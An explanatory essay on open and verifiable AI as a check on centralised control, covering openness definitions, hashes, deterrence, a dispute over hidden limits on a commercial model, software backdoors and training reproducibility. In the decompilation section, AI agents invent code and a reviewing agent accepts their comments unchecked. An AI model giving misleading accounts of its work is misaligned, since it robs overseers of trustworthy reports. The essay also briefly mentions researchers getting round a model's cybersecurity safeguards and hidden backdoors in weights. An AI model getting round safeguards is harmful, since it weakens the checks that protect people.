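# Open and Verifiable AI as a Check on Centralised Control

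## What parts of an AI system can the public inspect?

Most people use artificial intelligence as a remote service. A company trains a model, keeps it on its own computers and lets the public send it messages through a website or an app. Such a system is open to the extent that its developer publishes its parts for outsiders to read, run or change. It is verifiable to the extent that outsiders can check specific claims about it, such as "this service keeps no records", without having to trust whoever makes them. A system can have either property without the other.

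Much of the interest in open and verifiable AI comes from worry about centralised control, meaning the power of a few companies or governments to decide who may use an AI system, what it says and what it records. Those who hold this power can shut people out. For example, the licence for Meta's Llama models requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, *Untangling AI Openness*, 2026). They can also censor what a system says. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that users found would not discuss Tiananmen Square. Finally, they can use a system for surveillance, because a chatbot's operator can store someone's questions about an illness or a protest and pass them to an employer or the police.

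### From question to answer

When someone asks a chatbot about a banned book, the app sends the question to the company's servers, where a filter may block it before it reaches a model. Otherwise, routing software picks which of the company's models will answer. Other software adds the system prompt, a set of instructions from the operator that users usually can't see, and passes the combined text to the model. The model's weights are billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Specialised chips use the weights and the text to compute a reply, a step called inference. Another filter may check the reply on its way back, and the servers write a log entry. Training code set the weights earlier by processing a huge collection of text, the training data.

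If a chatbot refuses to answer a question, the cause could lie in its training data, its weights, its prompt or a filter. The user can't tell which from the refusal alone, so it matters which of these parts the developer has published.

**Training data.** Anyone can search a published dataset. Without one, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, a regulator can't look for bias in the data, a scientist can't tell whether it included the answers to a test, and a developer who suspects that a model would be safer without Reddit posts can't remove them and retrain. Developers often use smaller models to filter documents, and Nobel and colleagues observe that those models are often closed, so outsiders can't see what was removed from even a public dataset. Many developers publish no data. The French company Mistral declined to describe the data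 behind its 7B model, citing competition.

**Training code** shows how the developer filtered the data and how the model learned from it. An outsider also needs the data to try to repeat the training, but the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges that even a system's creators struggle to replicate its training reliably.

**Weights.** Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model privately, test it as often as they like and alter it by further training. A copy on a private computer need not send anything back to the developer, and the developer can't withdraw it. This makes weights the most useful single part for protecting against exclusion and surveillance. They are much less useful to read, because a model may be disposed to avoid the subject of Tiananmen Square without any line of text in its weights saying so.

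A small change to the **system prompt** can greatly change a chatbot's behaviour. xAI's Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler" within days of being told not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. Nobel and colleagues report that xAI and Anthropic publish their prompts, while OpenAI and Google keep theirs secret, partly to stop people gaming them. Readers of a published prompt can spot an instruction to avoid a topic, but they can't tell from it how the weights and filters affect the output, or whether the operator has since changed the text.

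Publishing a service's filters and routing rules would show which requests the operator blocks and which it sends to a different model, but not how the chosen model behaves. Two services with identical weights can act very differently because of the software around them. If a downloaded copy of a model talks freely about a banned book, that is weak evidence that the version on the developer's own website will do the same.

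**Serving software** is the code that runs the model, keeps the conversation history and connects the model to user accounts and outside tools. Outsiders who have this software can set up a rival service and look for code that records conversations. They can't see the original service's configuration or any private changes to its code.

**Hardware.** Nvidia and Google keep their AI chip designs proprietary, and developers who use Nvidia's chips depend in practice on Nvidia's programming interface. If the designs were published, others could study or copy the chips, but they could not manufacture them cheaply or learn anything from the designs about the programs a given machine is running. If only a few expensive clusters can run an open-weight model, the owners of those clusters control it in practice.

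Operators rarely if ever disclose **logs**, though these are the best record of how a system behaves in real use. Nobel and colleagues conclude that a system with open code and open weights can still be a black box once people are using it. But publishing raw logs would be a grave breach of privacy because they contain users' conversations. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition of open-source software, told FOSS Force (2025) that if an AI system remembers what people tell it, opening all of it means opening their conversations too. Someone worried about surveillance mostly wants evidence that the logs don't exist, which publishing can't provide.

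### What counts as open

Software is *source-available* if the public can read its code, even if the licence forbids modification, redistribution or commercial use. A model is *open-weight* if anyone can download and run its weights, whether or not the training data and code are public. It is *fully open* if the developer also releases the training code and either the training data or enough detail to rebuild it.

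The term "open source" is contested. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, released a separate definition for AI in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must release the complete code for training and running the system, the weights and other parameters, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". This information must explain where all the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and list the data that others can get from public sources or buy from third parties.

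The list of required items does not include the data itself, and the dispute has been about this omission. In its *Answers*, the Initiative argues that requiring the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Hospitals can't publish patient records, some Indigenous knowledge is protected in ways that rule out open sharing, and a text in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another. The Initiative adds that training data isn't quite equivalent to source code, because practitioners changing a finished model don't necessarily go back to the data. Volunteers who helped draft the definition judged the training and data-processing code more important than the data for changing a model.

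Among the critics, Kuhn (2024) wrote in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* that the term now departed significantly from what most software freedom advocates believe. The Free Software Foundation, an older campaigning group, holds that a machine-learning application is free only if all its training data is free as well, as quoted by FOSS Force. The Foundation's reason, according to slides from its talk at the FOSDEM developers' conference, is that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch, not only add training on top.

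To some extent the two camps are defending different freedoms. The Initiative's best arguments concern *modifying* a model, and it grants that data is important for *studying* one. Anyone checking a model for political bias is studying it, and if the data is withheld, they have to trust the developer's description of it, however thorough. The Initiative's own texts are also not entirely consistent. According to the *Answers*, developers must share any data they are legally free to share, whereas the definition requires only a list of public data and where to find it. The Initiative has since begun a series of public meetings on the definition's future, which it announced in November in *Open Source AI Salons* (2026).

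Few prominent models meet even the looser rule. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases in August and found that none of them includes "the data recipe the OSI [Open Source Initiative] definition asks for". The presentation is confusing because the ten points printed beside the comparison as "the OSI definition" come from the older definition for software, with requirements such as free redistribution, source code and no discrimination against fields of endeavour. None of the ten mentions data, so a model could satisfy them all and disclose nothing about its training. The finding about data makes sense only against the 2024 AI definition.

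That reading fits another count. *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, from the analyst firm RedMonk, looked at 40 models that were not closed and found none that qualified as open source under a similar test. Such models do exist. Five passed in trials by the Initiative's volunteers, including OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. RedMonk left those two out of its sample because they weren't competitive with the rest. The models that outsiders can study most thoroughly generally aren't the ones most people use.

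### Judging each part separately

Nobel and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for a single label for an AI system's openness. They argue that one label was enough for software because nearly everything of interest was in the source code. They divide an AI system into eight components (computing hardware, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, applications, and human labour), each with its own degree of openness and often its own owner. They also stress that closed components limit the openness of others. For example, if an open-source app is built on a closed model, the public still can't inspect the model it relies on. The label also has legal consequences. They note that the European Union's AI Act favours some models with openly licensed weights without requiring their developers to disclose the training data.

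People who otherwise disagree support this view. Amanda Brock, head of the British group OpenUK, told FOSS Force that openness in AI is meaningful only for individual components. She thinks the 2024 definition should never have been written. In May 2026, ministers of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, adopted a non-binding four-step scale of openness. Every step includes the weights and the code needed to run them.

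| G7 label | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Published | All published | Open source |
| Open Source AI | Published | Published, or described where sharing is legally or technically impossible | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Not required | Not required | Open source |
| Weights Available AI | Not required | Not required | Restricts use |

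Llama belongs in the bottom row because of its 700-million-user clause. The Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped to draft the text, acknowledges that the second row is stricter than the 2024 definition.

When openness is treated as a sliding scale, almost any release counts as open to some degree. A company can therefore gain a reputation for openness while disclosing little, a practice known as open-washing. The G7 text tries to address this by urging anyone who calls a system open to state which components are available and on what terms.

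Both the G7 scale and the 2024 definition describe something that people download, which leaves a bigger gap for anyone worried about censorship or surveillance. Neither requires an operator to publish its system prompt, its live filters or its policy on logs. A company could take a model from the top row of the table, put it behind a website, block whatever topics it liked and record every conversation, and the model would keep its label. Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* similarly argues that safety depends as much on the safeguards and governance around a model as on the model itself.

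### Published code and running code

Suppose an operator publishes everything, including the code for its servers, and researchers find nothing in the code that saves conversations. They now know what the published program does, but the machine in the company's data centre that receives users' messages may be running a version with one extra line that saves them. Researchers can't tell which version is running by reading the published code. They would need evidence from the machine itself, which is technically hard to produce.

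A system can also be verifiable without being open. A phone, for example, checks that an update comes from the manufacturer before installing it, although nobody outside the company can read the update's source code. This check relies on two tools from cryptography.

A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. The common method SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and the same file always gives the same result. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Some different files must share a hash, since there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody knows a practical way to find a pair. Brute force would take around 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, far more than any computer could make. So if a developer publishes the hash of a weights file, people who get the file from somewhere else can compute its hash and check that they have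 exactly the same file. A developer can also publish the hash of a secret file now and the file itself later, so that everyone can confirm it hasn't changed.

A hash doesn't show who made the file. An attacker who replaces the file on a website can also replace the hash printed next to it. A *digital signature* addresses this problem with two mathematically linked keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer gives to everyone. The signer computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then run a check that succeeds only if the signature came from the matching private key and the file is unaltered. The check is reliable as long as the signer hasn't lost control of the private key and the public key really is the signer's.

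Neither a hash nor a signature shows that a file is trustworthy or safe, since a developer can sign a biased model. Users also need the file itself to check either one. They can hash weights they download, but a remote service sends them only replies, so its operator can publish a valid signed hash of one program while running another.

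## Why might public inspection restrain those who control AI?

Any restraint from publishing a model or its server code has to come from what other people do with the published material, or from what the company expects them to do. A developer can still bias a model it publishes, and a company can still run different server code from the code it published. Publication could restrain them in four ways. Outsiders can detect an abuse. The people running a system may refrain from abuse because they fear detection. Users can leave by running or modifying their own copy. Parties who distrust each other, such as rival companies or governments, can rely on the same system because each can check it. All four are often called transparency, but they have different requirements, and a release that helps with one may not help with another.

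### Detection and deterrence

Outsiders can detect an abuse only if it leaves a trace in something they can examine. A published system prompt, for example, does not reveal a filter that the operator keeps secret.

Someone with the right skills also has to look. *Transparent to whom?* (Kemper and Kolkman, 2019) argues that there is no algorithmic accountability without a critical audience. Serious faults have gone unnoticed in public code for years because nobody competent was reading it. Whoever finds a fault then has to convince other people, which is much easier with a file that anyone can download than with a screenshot of a chatbot's reply. An operator can call the screenshot a fake or a fluke and change the system the same day.

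Inspecting a language model mostly means experimenting with it. Jay Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, makes this case for open models in *Open vs. Closed* (2025). He argues that language models are unpredictable and hard to interpret even in the best circumstances, so researchers need the freedom to test them and take them apart to find bias, censorship or security traps.

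Deterrence works before any abuse happens. Suppose a company would gain G by quietly favouring its own products in a chatbot's answers, would lose L if the public found out, and estimates the chance of that at p. In the simplest economic model, the company holds back if p × L is greater than G. If the gain is $10 million and the loss would be $100 million, an estimated chance of detection above 10% is enough to deter it.

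Publishing parts of the system raises p, the probability that abuse is detected, but has little effect on L, the company's loss if it is caught. L depends on whether customers, courts or employees punish the company afterwards. If users have nowhere else to go and no regulator acts, L is close to zero and even certain detection would deter very little. When only some parts are published, a company that fears scrutiny of its weights can also put the bias in an unpublished filter instead. Deterrence only affects deliberate abuse, so it doesn't prevent bias that the developer doesn't know about.

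It's hard to measure how well public inspection restrains those who control AI. A clean record could mean that inspection deterred abuse, that inspectors missed it, or that nobody was tempted.

### The option to leave

To leave a service but keep using its model, users need the weights, a licence that lets them use and change the model, suitable hardware, and enough skill to run it. Their copy also has to be good enough to be worth the trouble. Whether many people can meet these conditions depends largely on who owns the hardware.

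Escaping an abuse requires different kinds of openness from detecting it. Source-available code under a licence that forbids reuse lets people find an abuse but not escape it. People can run an open-weight model privately, but if its training data is secret, they know little about how it came to behave as it does.

Unlike the other mechanisms, leaving doesn't depend on proving anything. Someone who merely suspects that a chatbot's operator is storing conversations can run a model at home instead. This works less well against bias, because a copy of a biased model is just as biased, so the user has to change it. Stanley's example is the search company Perplexity, which retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to remove its Chinese political censorship. It's unclear how thorough such retraining can be, as Stanley acknowledges, but nobody outside the company can even attempt it with a closed model.

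### Security that everyone can rely on

The fullest case for systems that distrustful parties can share is *The importance of full-stack openness and verifiability*, which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published on his website in September 2025. He argues that people already rely on digital systems for their conversations and money, and increasingly for their health, so whoever controls these systems has a great deal of power over their users. He wants the systems to be open, so that others can study, reuse and build on them, and verifiable, so that users can check what they are relying on. He wants this to apply to the "full stack", from applications down to hardware, because a trustworthy app offers little protection on a compromised chip.

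Buterin concedes that plenty of proprietary systems are secure. But he claims that a company that keeps its code secret can't give everyone else *common knowledge* that its system is secure, even if the code is good and the system is never breached.

In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is a much stronger condition than everyone knowing the fact.

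The extra levels matter, for example, when two political parties must agree on a program for counting votes. A company offers a flawless program but keeps its code secret. Experts from party A inspect it under a confidentiality agreement and are satisfied. This does little to reassure party B, which has no reason to believe A, so B's experts make their own confidential inspection and are satisfied too. Both parties now know that the program is sound, but neither knows that the other knows. Each still has to expect the other to claim fraud if it loses. If the code is public, each party can have its own experts inspect it and can see that the other is free to do the same, so neither has to rely on the other's word or the company's.

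The same problem arises when a government considers using a foreign company's model, or when a business asks a competitor's chatbot for help with its product plans.

Buterin's claim seems right for large groups but too strong for small ones. The two parties could inspect the secret code together and watch each other reach a verdict, which would give them common knowledge without publishing the code. This would not work for a service with millions of users, because most could not attend the inspection and many would sign up after it.

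Publication also falls short of what Buterin wants, especially for AI, because experts can't read weights line by line as they can a vote-counting program. A published hash can make it common knowledge that everyone has the same weights file, even if nobody knows whether the file contains a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only with a secret trigger). Users of a remote service would also need evidence that it is running that file. Shared reliance is the most demanding of the four mechanisms because it needs both openness and verification, whereas detection can succeed through luck or a single leaked document.

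### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

A dispute in June 2026 tested several of these ideas. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model for the general public. It also published a 319-page system card, a document that reports a model's test results and safeguards. Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that screened for requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When a request triggered a classifier, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice.

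Anthropic treated requests about "frontier LLM development" differently. These included requests for help with the software that trains large models, or with designing AI chips. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied out the original passage the next day. Anthropic had written that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would go on answering, only less effectively. The company named three possible methods:

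- *Prompt modification* changes the text that reaches the model.
- *Steering vectors* are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* adjusts the model's behaviour by training a small number of weights.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

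The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) still explained that the company had the restriction because it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. The company's terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models.

Protests began within hours. Jonathon Ready, who runs a small travel app and trains some of its models, had read the passage in the card. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) pointed out that a developer who got bad advice from Claude could no longer tell whether the model had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable, or a hidden policy had taken effect. Others objected to the distribution of power. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained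 that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried.

Anthropic gave way on June 10 and apologised, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." It would now visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and give developers who reached the model through their own software a reason for any refusal. The company revised the card on June 11. It kept the restriction itself, with the further justification that it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to catch up with the United States in chips and the software that runs them, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*.

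Anthropic also explained, in a post that Willison reproduced, that it had hidden the limits so it could release the model quickly with few false positives. A visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. A hidden one can be aimed more narrowly. This reasoning has some merit, since an attacker can learn from a visible refusal which wording set off the filter and rephrase until something gets through. But hiding the limit deprives honest users of the same information. Visible limits have a drawback for users too, as the company warned Goldman that they might see more false positives while it refined the filters.

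### Which mechanisms the case supports

How outsiders found out about Fable 5's hidden limits matters here, and there is no good evidence that anyone discovered them by testing. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* says that researchers noticed the model quietly rerouting their requests and that the documentation did not mention it. This is wrong, since Ready was quoting the documentation on the day of the release. Futurism quotes a complaint that Anthropic's filters were already interfering with research on running models on graphics chips, but the visible filters could have caused that.

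Outside testers might never have discovered the limits. If the limits affected 0.03% of traffic, a tester who sent 1,000 typical requests had only about a one-in-four chance of triggering them at least once. People who build models would have triggered them more often, but they would have seen only a disappointing answer, which every model sometimes gives. To show that Fable 5 was being limited, testers would have needed to run many tasks through both the public service and an unrestricted copy of the model, then compare the results. Nobody outside Anthropic could download such a copy. Publishing the weights would have provided one, although the weights alone wouldn't have revealed the limits, which Anthropic applied while the model was running.

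So the case supports only a weak form of the claim about detection. Critics quickly read a very long document and understood the significance of one paragraph, which was on page 13, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. But that paragraph was Anthropic's own admission, and without it they would have had nothing to protest about.

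The evidence on deterrence is mixed. The prospect of a backlash didn't stop Anthropic from hiding the limits, though fear of later exposure may have been one reason it disclosed them. Other companies have now seen how such a policy can hurt a company. They could conclude that they shouldn't secretly weaken their models, or that they should avoid documenting it when they do. Deterrence is reliable only if the chance of detection doesn't depend on the offender's honesty, and in this case it depended almost entirely on Anthropic's honesty.

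Customers could switch to a rival, but they could not take a copy of Fable 5 with them. Their ability to switch may have helped change Anthropic's mind, as may the damage to its reputation among researchers. A stronger reason for having copies emerged two days later, on June 12, when the US government ordered Anthropic to deny Fable 5 to all foreign nationals. To comply, the company suspended it for every customer, including Americans. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* recounts that the order reportedly followed a warning that researchers at Amazon had got around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that access was back by July 1. Such an order could not have switched off copies that people had already downloaded. This is an advantage for users but a serious drawback for a government that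 believes the model is dangerous.

The episode mostly shows a lack of shared reliance. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could not trust the best model in the world to work in his own field. He welcomed the reversal but thought it did not fully restore trust. He has a point, because outsiders also can't check Anthropic's new promise that users would see the safeguard every time it acted. They know about the first hidden limit because the company told them, and they would probably learn of a second one the same way.

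Disclosure followed by public protest changed the policy. This did not require an open model, but it did require a company that was willing to disclose and cared what its customers thought.

### Seeing a system and having power over it

The reversal satisfied critics who objected mainly to the secrecy. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic could legitimately stop others from using its products to develop frontier models, but that the concealment was a serious mistake, which the company fixed within 48 hours.

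Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, saw a deeper problem. In his June 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he wrote of Anthropic's leaders: "The problem is that they assumed the decision was theirs to make." He accepts that advanced AI could help people mount cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and he regards many of those running the leading companies as thoughtful. But he argues that good intentions are not a system of government, and that a few companies are coming to decide who may work at the frontier and which lines of research they may pursue. Making the safeguard visible let researchers see the limit but gave them no say in it.

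*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) makes the main objection to relying on public inspection. It criticises the reasoning, which it traces to the Enlightenment, that observation produces knowledge and that knowledge makes it possible to govern a system and hold its owners to account. It lists ten places where this reasoning can fail. The most important for centralised control is that exposure works by shame, so it only affects people who can be shamed. The paper's example is data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, which have so far withstood calls for transparency about what they do. If corrupt practices continue after everyone knows about them, the result may be more cynicism and perhaps more corruption.

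Ananny and Crawford also argue that transparency puts the burden on individuals to find information, interpret it and work out what matters. Organisations can exploit this by releasing so much information that readers miss what is important. Even full access doesn't guarantee understanding. Engineers with complete access to image-recognition systems couldn't say exactly where the systems' racist errors came from. A published version of a system may also be out of date after the next update. Ananny and Crawford think that access to code may be necessary for accountability but is never sufficient, and that investigators should also study the people and institutions around it.

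In the Fable 5 case, public exposure led Anthropic to change its policy, even though the policy appeared in one paragraph of a 319-page document. The people who protested were Anthropic's customers and professional peers, so the company was vulnerable to their disapproval. Data brokers are not vulnerable in the same way, because their customers are mostly not the people in their files.

Defenders of open models can reply that the option to leave supplies some of the missing power. Someone who has a model's weights can try to remove a restriction themselves instead of shaming the developer into removing it. The option can also help people who never use it. The economist Albert Hirschman, who called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice", argued in 1970 that complaints carry more weight when the people making them could credibly go elsewhere. In the earlier model of deterrence, a good open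 alternative raises L, the loss a company suffers when the public finds out.

This is a good reply, but it applies in fewer cases than its supporters would like. It requires an alternative that is nearly as capable, and there was no open copy of Fable 5 to move to in June. Konwinski wants to fill the gap with a research commons that has frontier-scale computing power, public and charitable money, and access to the most advanced models. He concedes that even a well-funded commons would not match the budgets of the largest private laboratories, but he hopes that scarcity would push its researchers towards ideas that those laboratories overlook.

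The option to leave also belongs to whoever chooses the system, who often isn't the person it affects. If an employer uses a biased model to sort job applications, the employer can switch to a different one, but an applicant who downloads the model and documents the bias still has to apply through the employer's version.

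## Can outsiders check how a model was built?

Programmers have checked each other's software for decades, and their experience is a good guide to what outsiders can learn about an AI model. A programmer writes source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler then translates the source into a file of machine instructions, and most users receive only that file. To trust that file, a user needs to know that the source is sound and that the file came from it.

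### Do people read public code?

The programmer Eric Raymond wrote in 1999 that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The best-known test of this claim is Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, the free software that encrypts much of the web's traffic. OpenSSL let one computer send another a short message and state its length, and the other sent the message back to show that the connection was still open. The code never compared the stated length with the real one. An attacker could send four letters, give their length as 64 kilobytes, and get back the four letters followed by whatever was next to them in the server's memory, which sometimes included passwords or the server's private keys.

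The faulty code had been public for more than two years before Google's security team and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the bug in 2014. The Register (2014) reported that perhaps only the code's author and the developer who approved it had studied it before its release. At the time, OpenSSL had 429,699 lines of code, and the foundation behind it had one full-time developer and about $2,000 a year in donations, which it supplemented with consulting work. Steve Marquess, a founding partner, told Communications of the ACM that making code public achieves nothing unless somebody has the time and motivation to read it.

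AI has since made it much easier to review code. On January 27, 2026, OpenSSL announced twelve new vulnerabilities, all found by an AI system, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*. AISLE, the company behind the system, says some of the flaws had been in the code for decades. This supports Raymond's claim, although attackers can use such tools too. Plenty of AI systems could now check public code, but a few companies decide who can use the best ones. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports that after Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of bugs, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system, Anthropic gave only about 50 organisations access to the model.

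### Does the program match its source?

Heartbleed was an accident, but in 2024 someone deliberately put a backdoor into xz Utils, a set of free compression tools used across Linux systems. A person reading the project's public code would not have seen most of the backdoor.

Andres Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, explained how the backdoor worked. Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files, and did nothing by itself. The line that activated it appeared only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source that Linux distributions download. When a distribution built its own version of xz from an archive, this line ran a script that unpacked the hidden code and added it to the program. The added code interfered with how ssh, the standard tool for controlling a computer remotely,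 checks login keys. Freund thought this probably let the attacker in without permission.

Freund found the backdoor by noticing that ssh logins were using a lot of processing power, rather than by reviewing code. He measured a failed login at 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. By then the backdoor had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux. If it had run faster, it might have reached millions of servers.

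A reader who compared the xz archive with the repository could at least have spotted the extra line. Ken Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how to leave no trace in any source code at all. Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, attacked the compiler:

1. Change the compiler's source so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password that works for every account.
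2. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice that, so add a further rule. Whenever the compiler compiles a new copy of itself, it inserts both rules into the copy.
3. Compile this source once, install the result as the official compiler, and delete both rules from the source.

The compiler's source is now clean, but the installed compiler still puts both rules into every new compiler it builds and the secret password into every login program. Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

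### Reproducible builds

*Reproducible builds* solve part of this problem. Two people who compile the same source often get different files, because compilers record details such as the time and folder names. Developers can remove these differences so that the same source, in the same build environment, always produces a bit-for-bit identical file, as heise's *Debian 14* explains. Independent parties can then compile the source and compare hashes. If an attacker has tampered with the official build machine, the official file's hash won't match theirs.

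The release team for Debian, a widely used version of Linux, announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". It now keeps new packages out of the next version if others can't reproduce them, with some exceptions. Over 98% of packages for that version already passed in May, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*. AI developers mostly use Python, which is further behind. Cannon (2026) notes in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* that Python's main public collection of packages still lacks a defined way to do reproducible builds.

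A matching hash shows only that a particular compiler built a file from a particular source. If every Linux distribution had rebuilt xz from the compromised archive in the same way, they could all have got the same backdoored file. Their files would also match if they all used Thompson's compiler.

David A. Wheeler worked out an answer to Thompson in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. To test a suspect compiler, A, someone compiles its source with an unrelated compiler, B. This produces a new compiler, C, which should do the same job as A although its machine code is different. They then use C to compile A's source again. If A has not been tampered with and its build is reproducible, the output will be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's rules, the output will lack them and so differ from A, unless B contains the same trick. With Wheeler's method, users no longer have to trust a single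 compiler, only that two unrelated compilers don't share a backdoor, which is much safer.

### Recovering source code with AI

By October 2026, withholding source code protected a company much less than it used to, because AI agents were rebuilding readable source from finished programs, a process called decompilation. Volunteers had done this by hand for video games, and a moderately sized game took a team years. The site that tracked their progress, decomp.dev, announced that month that it was shutting down because AI had broken the community side of the work (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*).

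TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains why decompilation suits AI well. An agent writes source code, compiles it with the game's original compiler and settings, and compares the result with the original binary byte for byte. It can repeat this for hours without a person grading its work. TechSpot adds that many of the recent successes came from finishing projects that volunteers had already worked on for five or six years.

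The comparison is essential. Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, describes using agents to decompile a first-person shooter. After a month they had covered about 80% of it. The game started and loaded maps, and the code was very readable, but it was wrong. The agents had invented some logic and left out other parts, and another agent that was supposed to review their work had accepted the explanations in their comments. Heumann's team realised that they needed an automatic check against the original. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, 83% of the game's functions now match byte for byte. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that language models read and write.)

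Published source matters less than it once did for programs that people have copies of. If a company releases a chatbot app for phones, researchers can decompile it to look for code that copies users' contacts, whether or not the company wants them to. If the decompiled code compiles to a byte-for-byte match of the app, they also have evidence that the code they are reading produces the program people run, which published source alone doesn't provide. They may still have no legal right to reuse the code.

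None of this helps with a remote server, because the company never hands over the program. It doesn't help with weights either, because they have no human-written source for an agent to reconstruct. The nearest equivalent is the training data, and a model retains only fragments of it verbatim.

### Rerunning the training

Training data and code are like source code, the training run is like the compiler, and the weights are like the finished program. An outsider with the data and code could therefore repeat the training and compare hashes, as Debian does with software. This rarely works, partly because computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total.

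Computers store most fractions approximately and round after each operation, so the order of additions can affect the answer. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. AI developers often use coarser rounding to save time and memory. In bfloat16, a popular 16-bit format, the next number it can represent after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 rounds back to 256, and so does adding another 1. But adding the two 1s first and then adding the result to 256 gives 258.

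Training divides its sums among thousands of processors, and the order in which they combine their results can vary from run to run, which slightly changes the rounding. These differences can grow because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Two runs with the same code and data usually produce models that behave similarly but have different weights, and so entirely different hashes. An outsider who repeats the training and gets a different hash can't tell whether the cause was rounding or a secret addition to the training data.

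Developers can make training more repeatable by fixing the order of operations, which slows it somewhat, but this may fail if the outsider has different chips. In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed a method for handling different chips. The developer trains with extra precision, rounds the intermediate results, and records which way borderline values were rounded. An auditor then repeats the training, using the record to round those values the same way. The researchers reproduced training runs exactly on three types of Nvidia chip, although their largest language model was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights, which is very small by today's standards.

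The other obstacle is the cost of repeating the training. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. The larger version of Apertus, a model from a Swiss public consortium, has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which required roughly 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second would take about 4.4 million hours, so an outsider who rented such chips for $2 an hour would pay almost $9 million. A university is unlikely to spend that much to check another developer's claims, and the leading commercial models cost far more to train.

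### What fully open models let outsiders check

Outsiders can learn a lot from a fully open model without repeating its training. Mozilla writes that the Swiss consortium released its entire model, including the weights, data and training code. The Allen Institute for AI did the same for OLMo 3, which it released in November 2025 in versions with 7 and 32 billion weights. It also published checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different stages of training.

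The easiest claims to check are about what is in the published data. Apertus's developers say they left out pages from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, even pages collected before the site opted out. Anyone can list such sites and search the data for them. Researchers can also count how many documents about an election came from state media. The Allen Institute's OlmoTrace tool finds passages in OLMo's answers that appear word for word in its training data. A match suggests where an answer might have come from but doesn't prove it, since the model could have learned the same thing from other documents.

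Checkpoints let researchers run experiments. If they suspect that a group of documents made a model politically biased, they can go back to a checkpoint from before the model was trained on those documents and continue training without them. This takes much less computing than starting again, and it tests whether the documents caused the bias, which people can't learn by reading the data.

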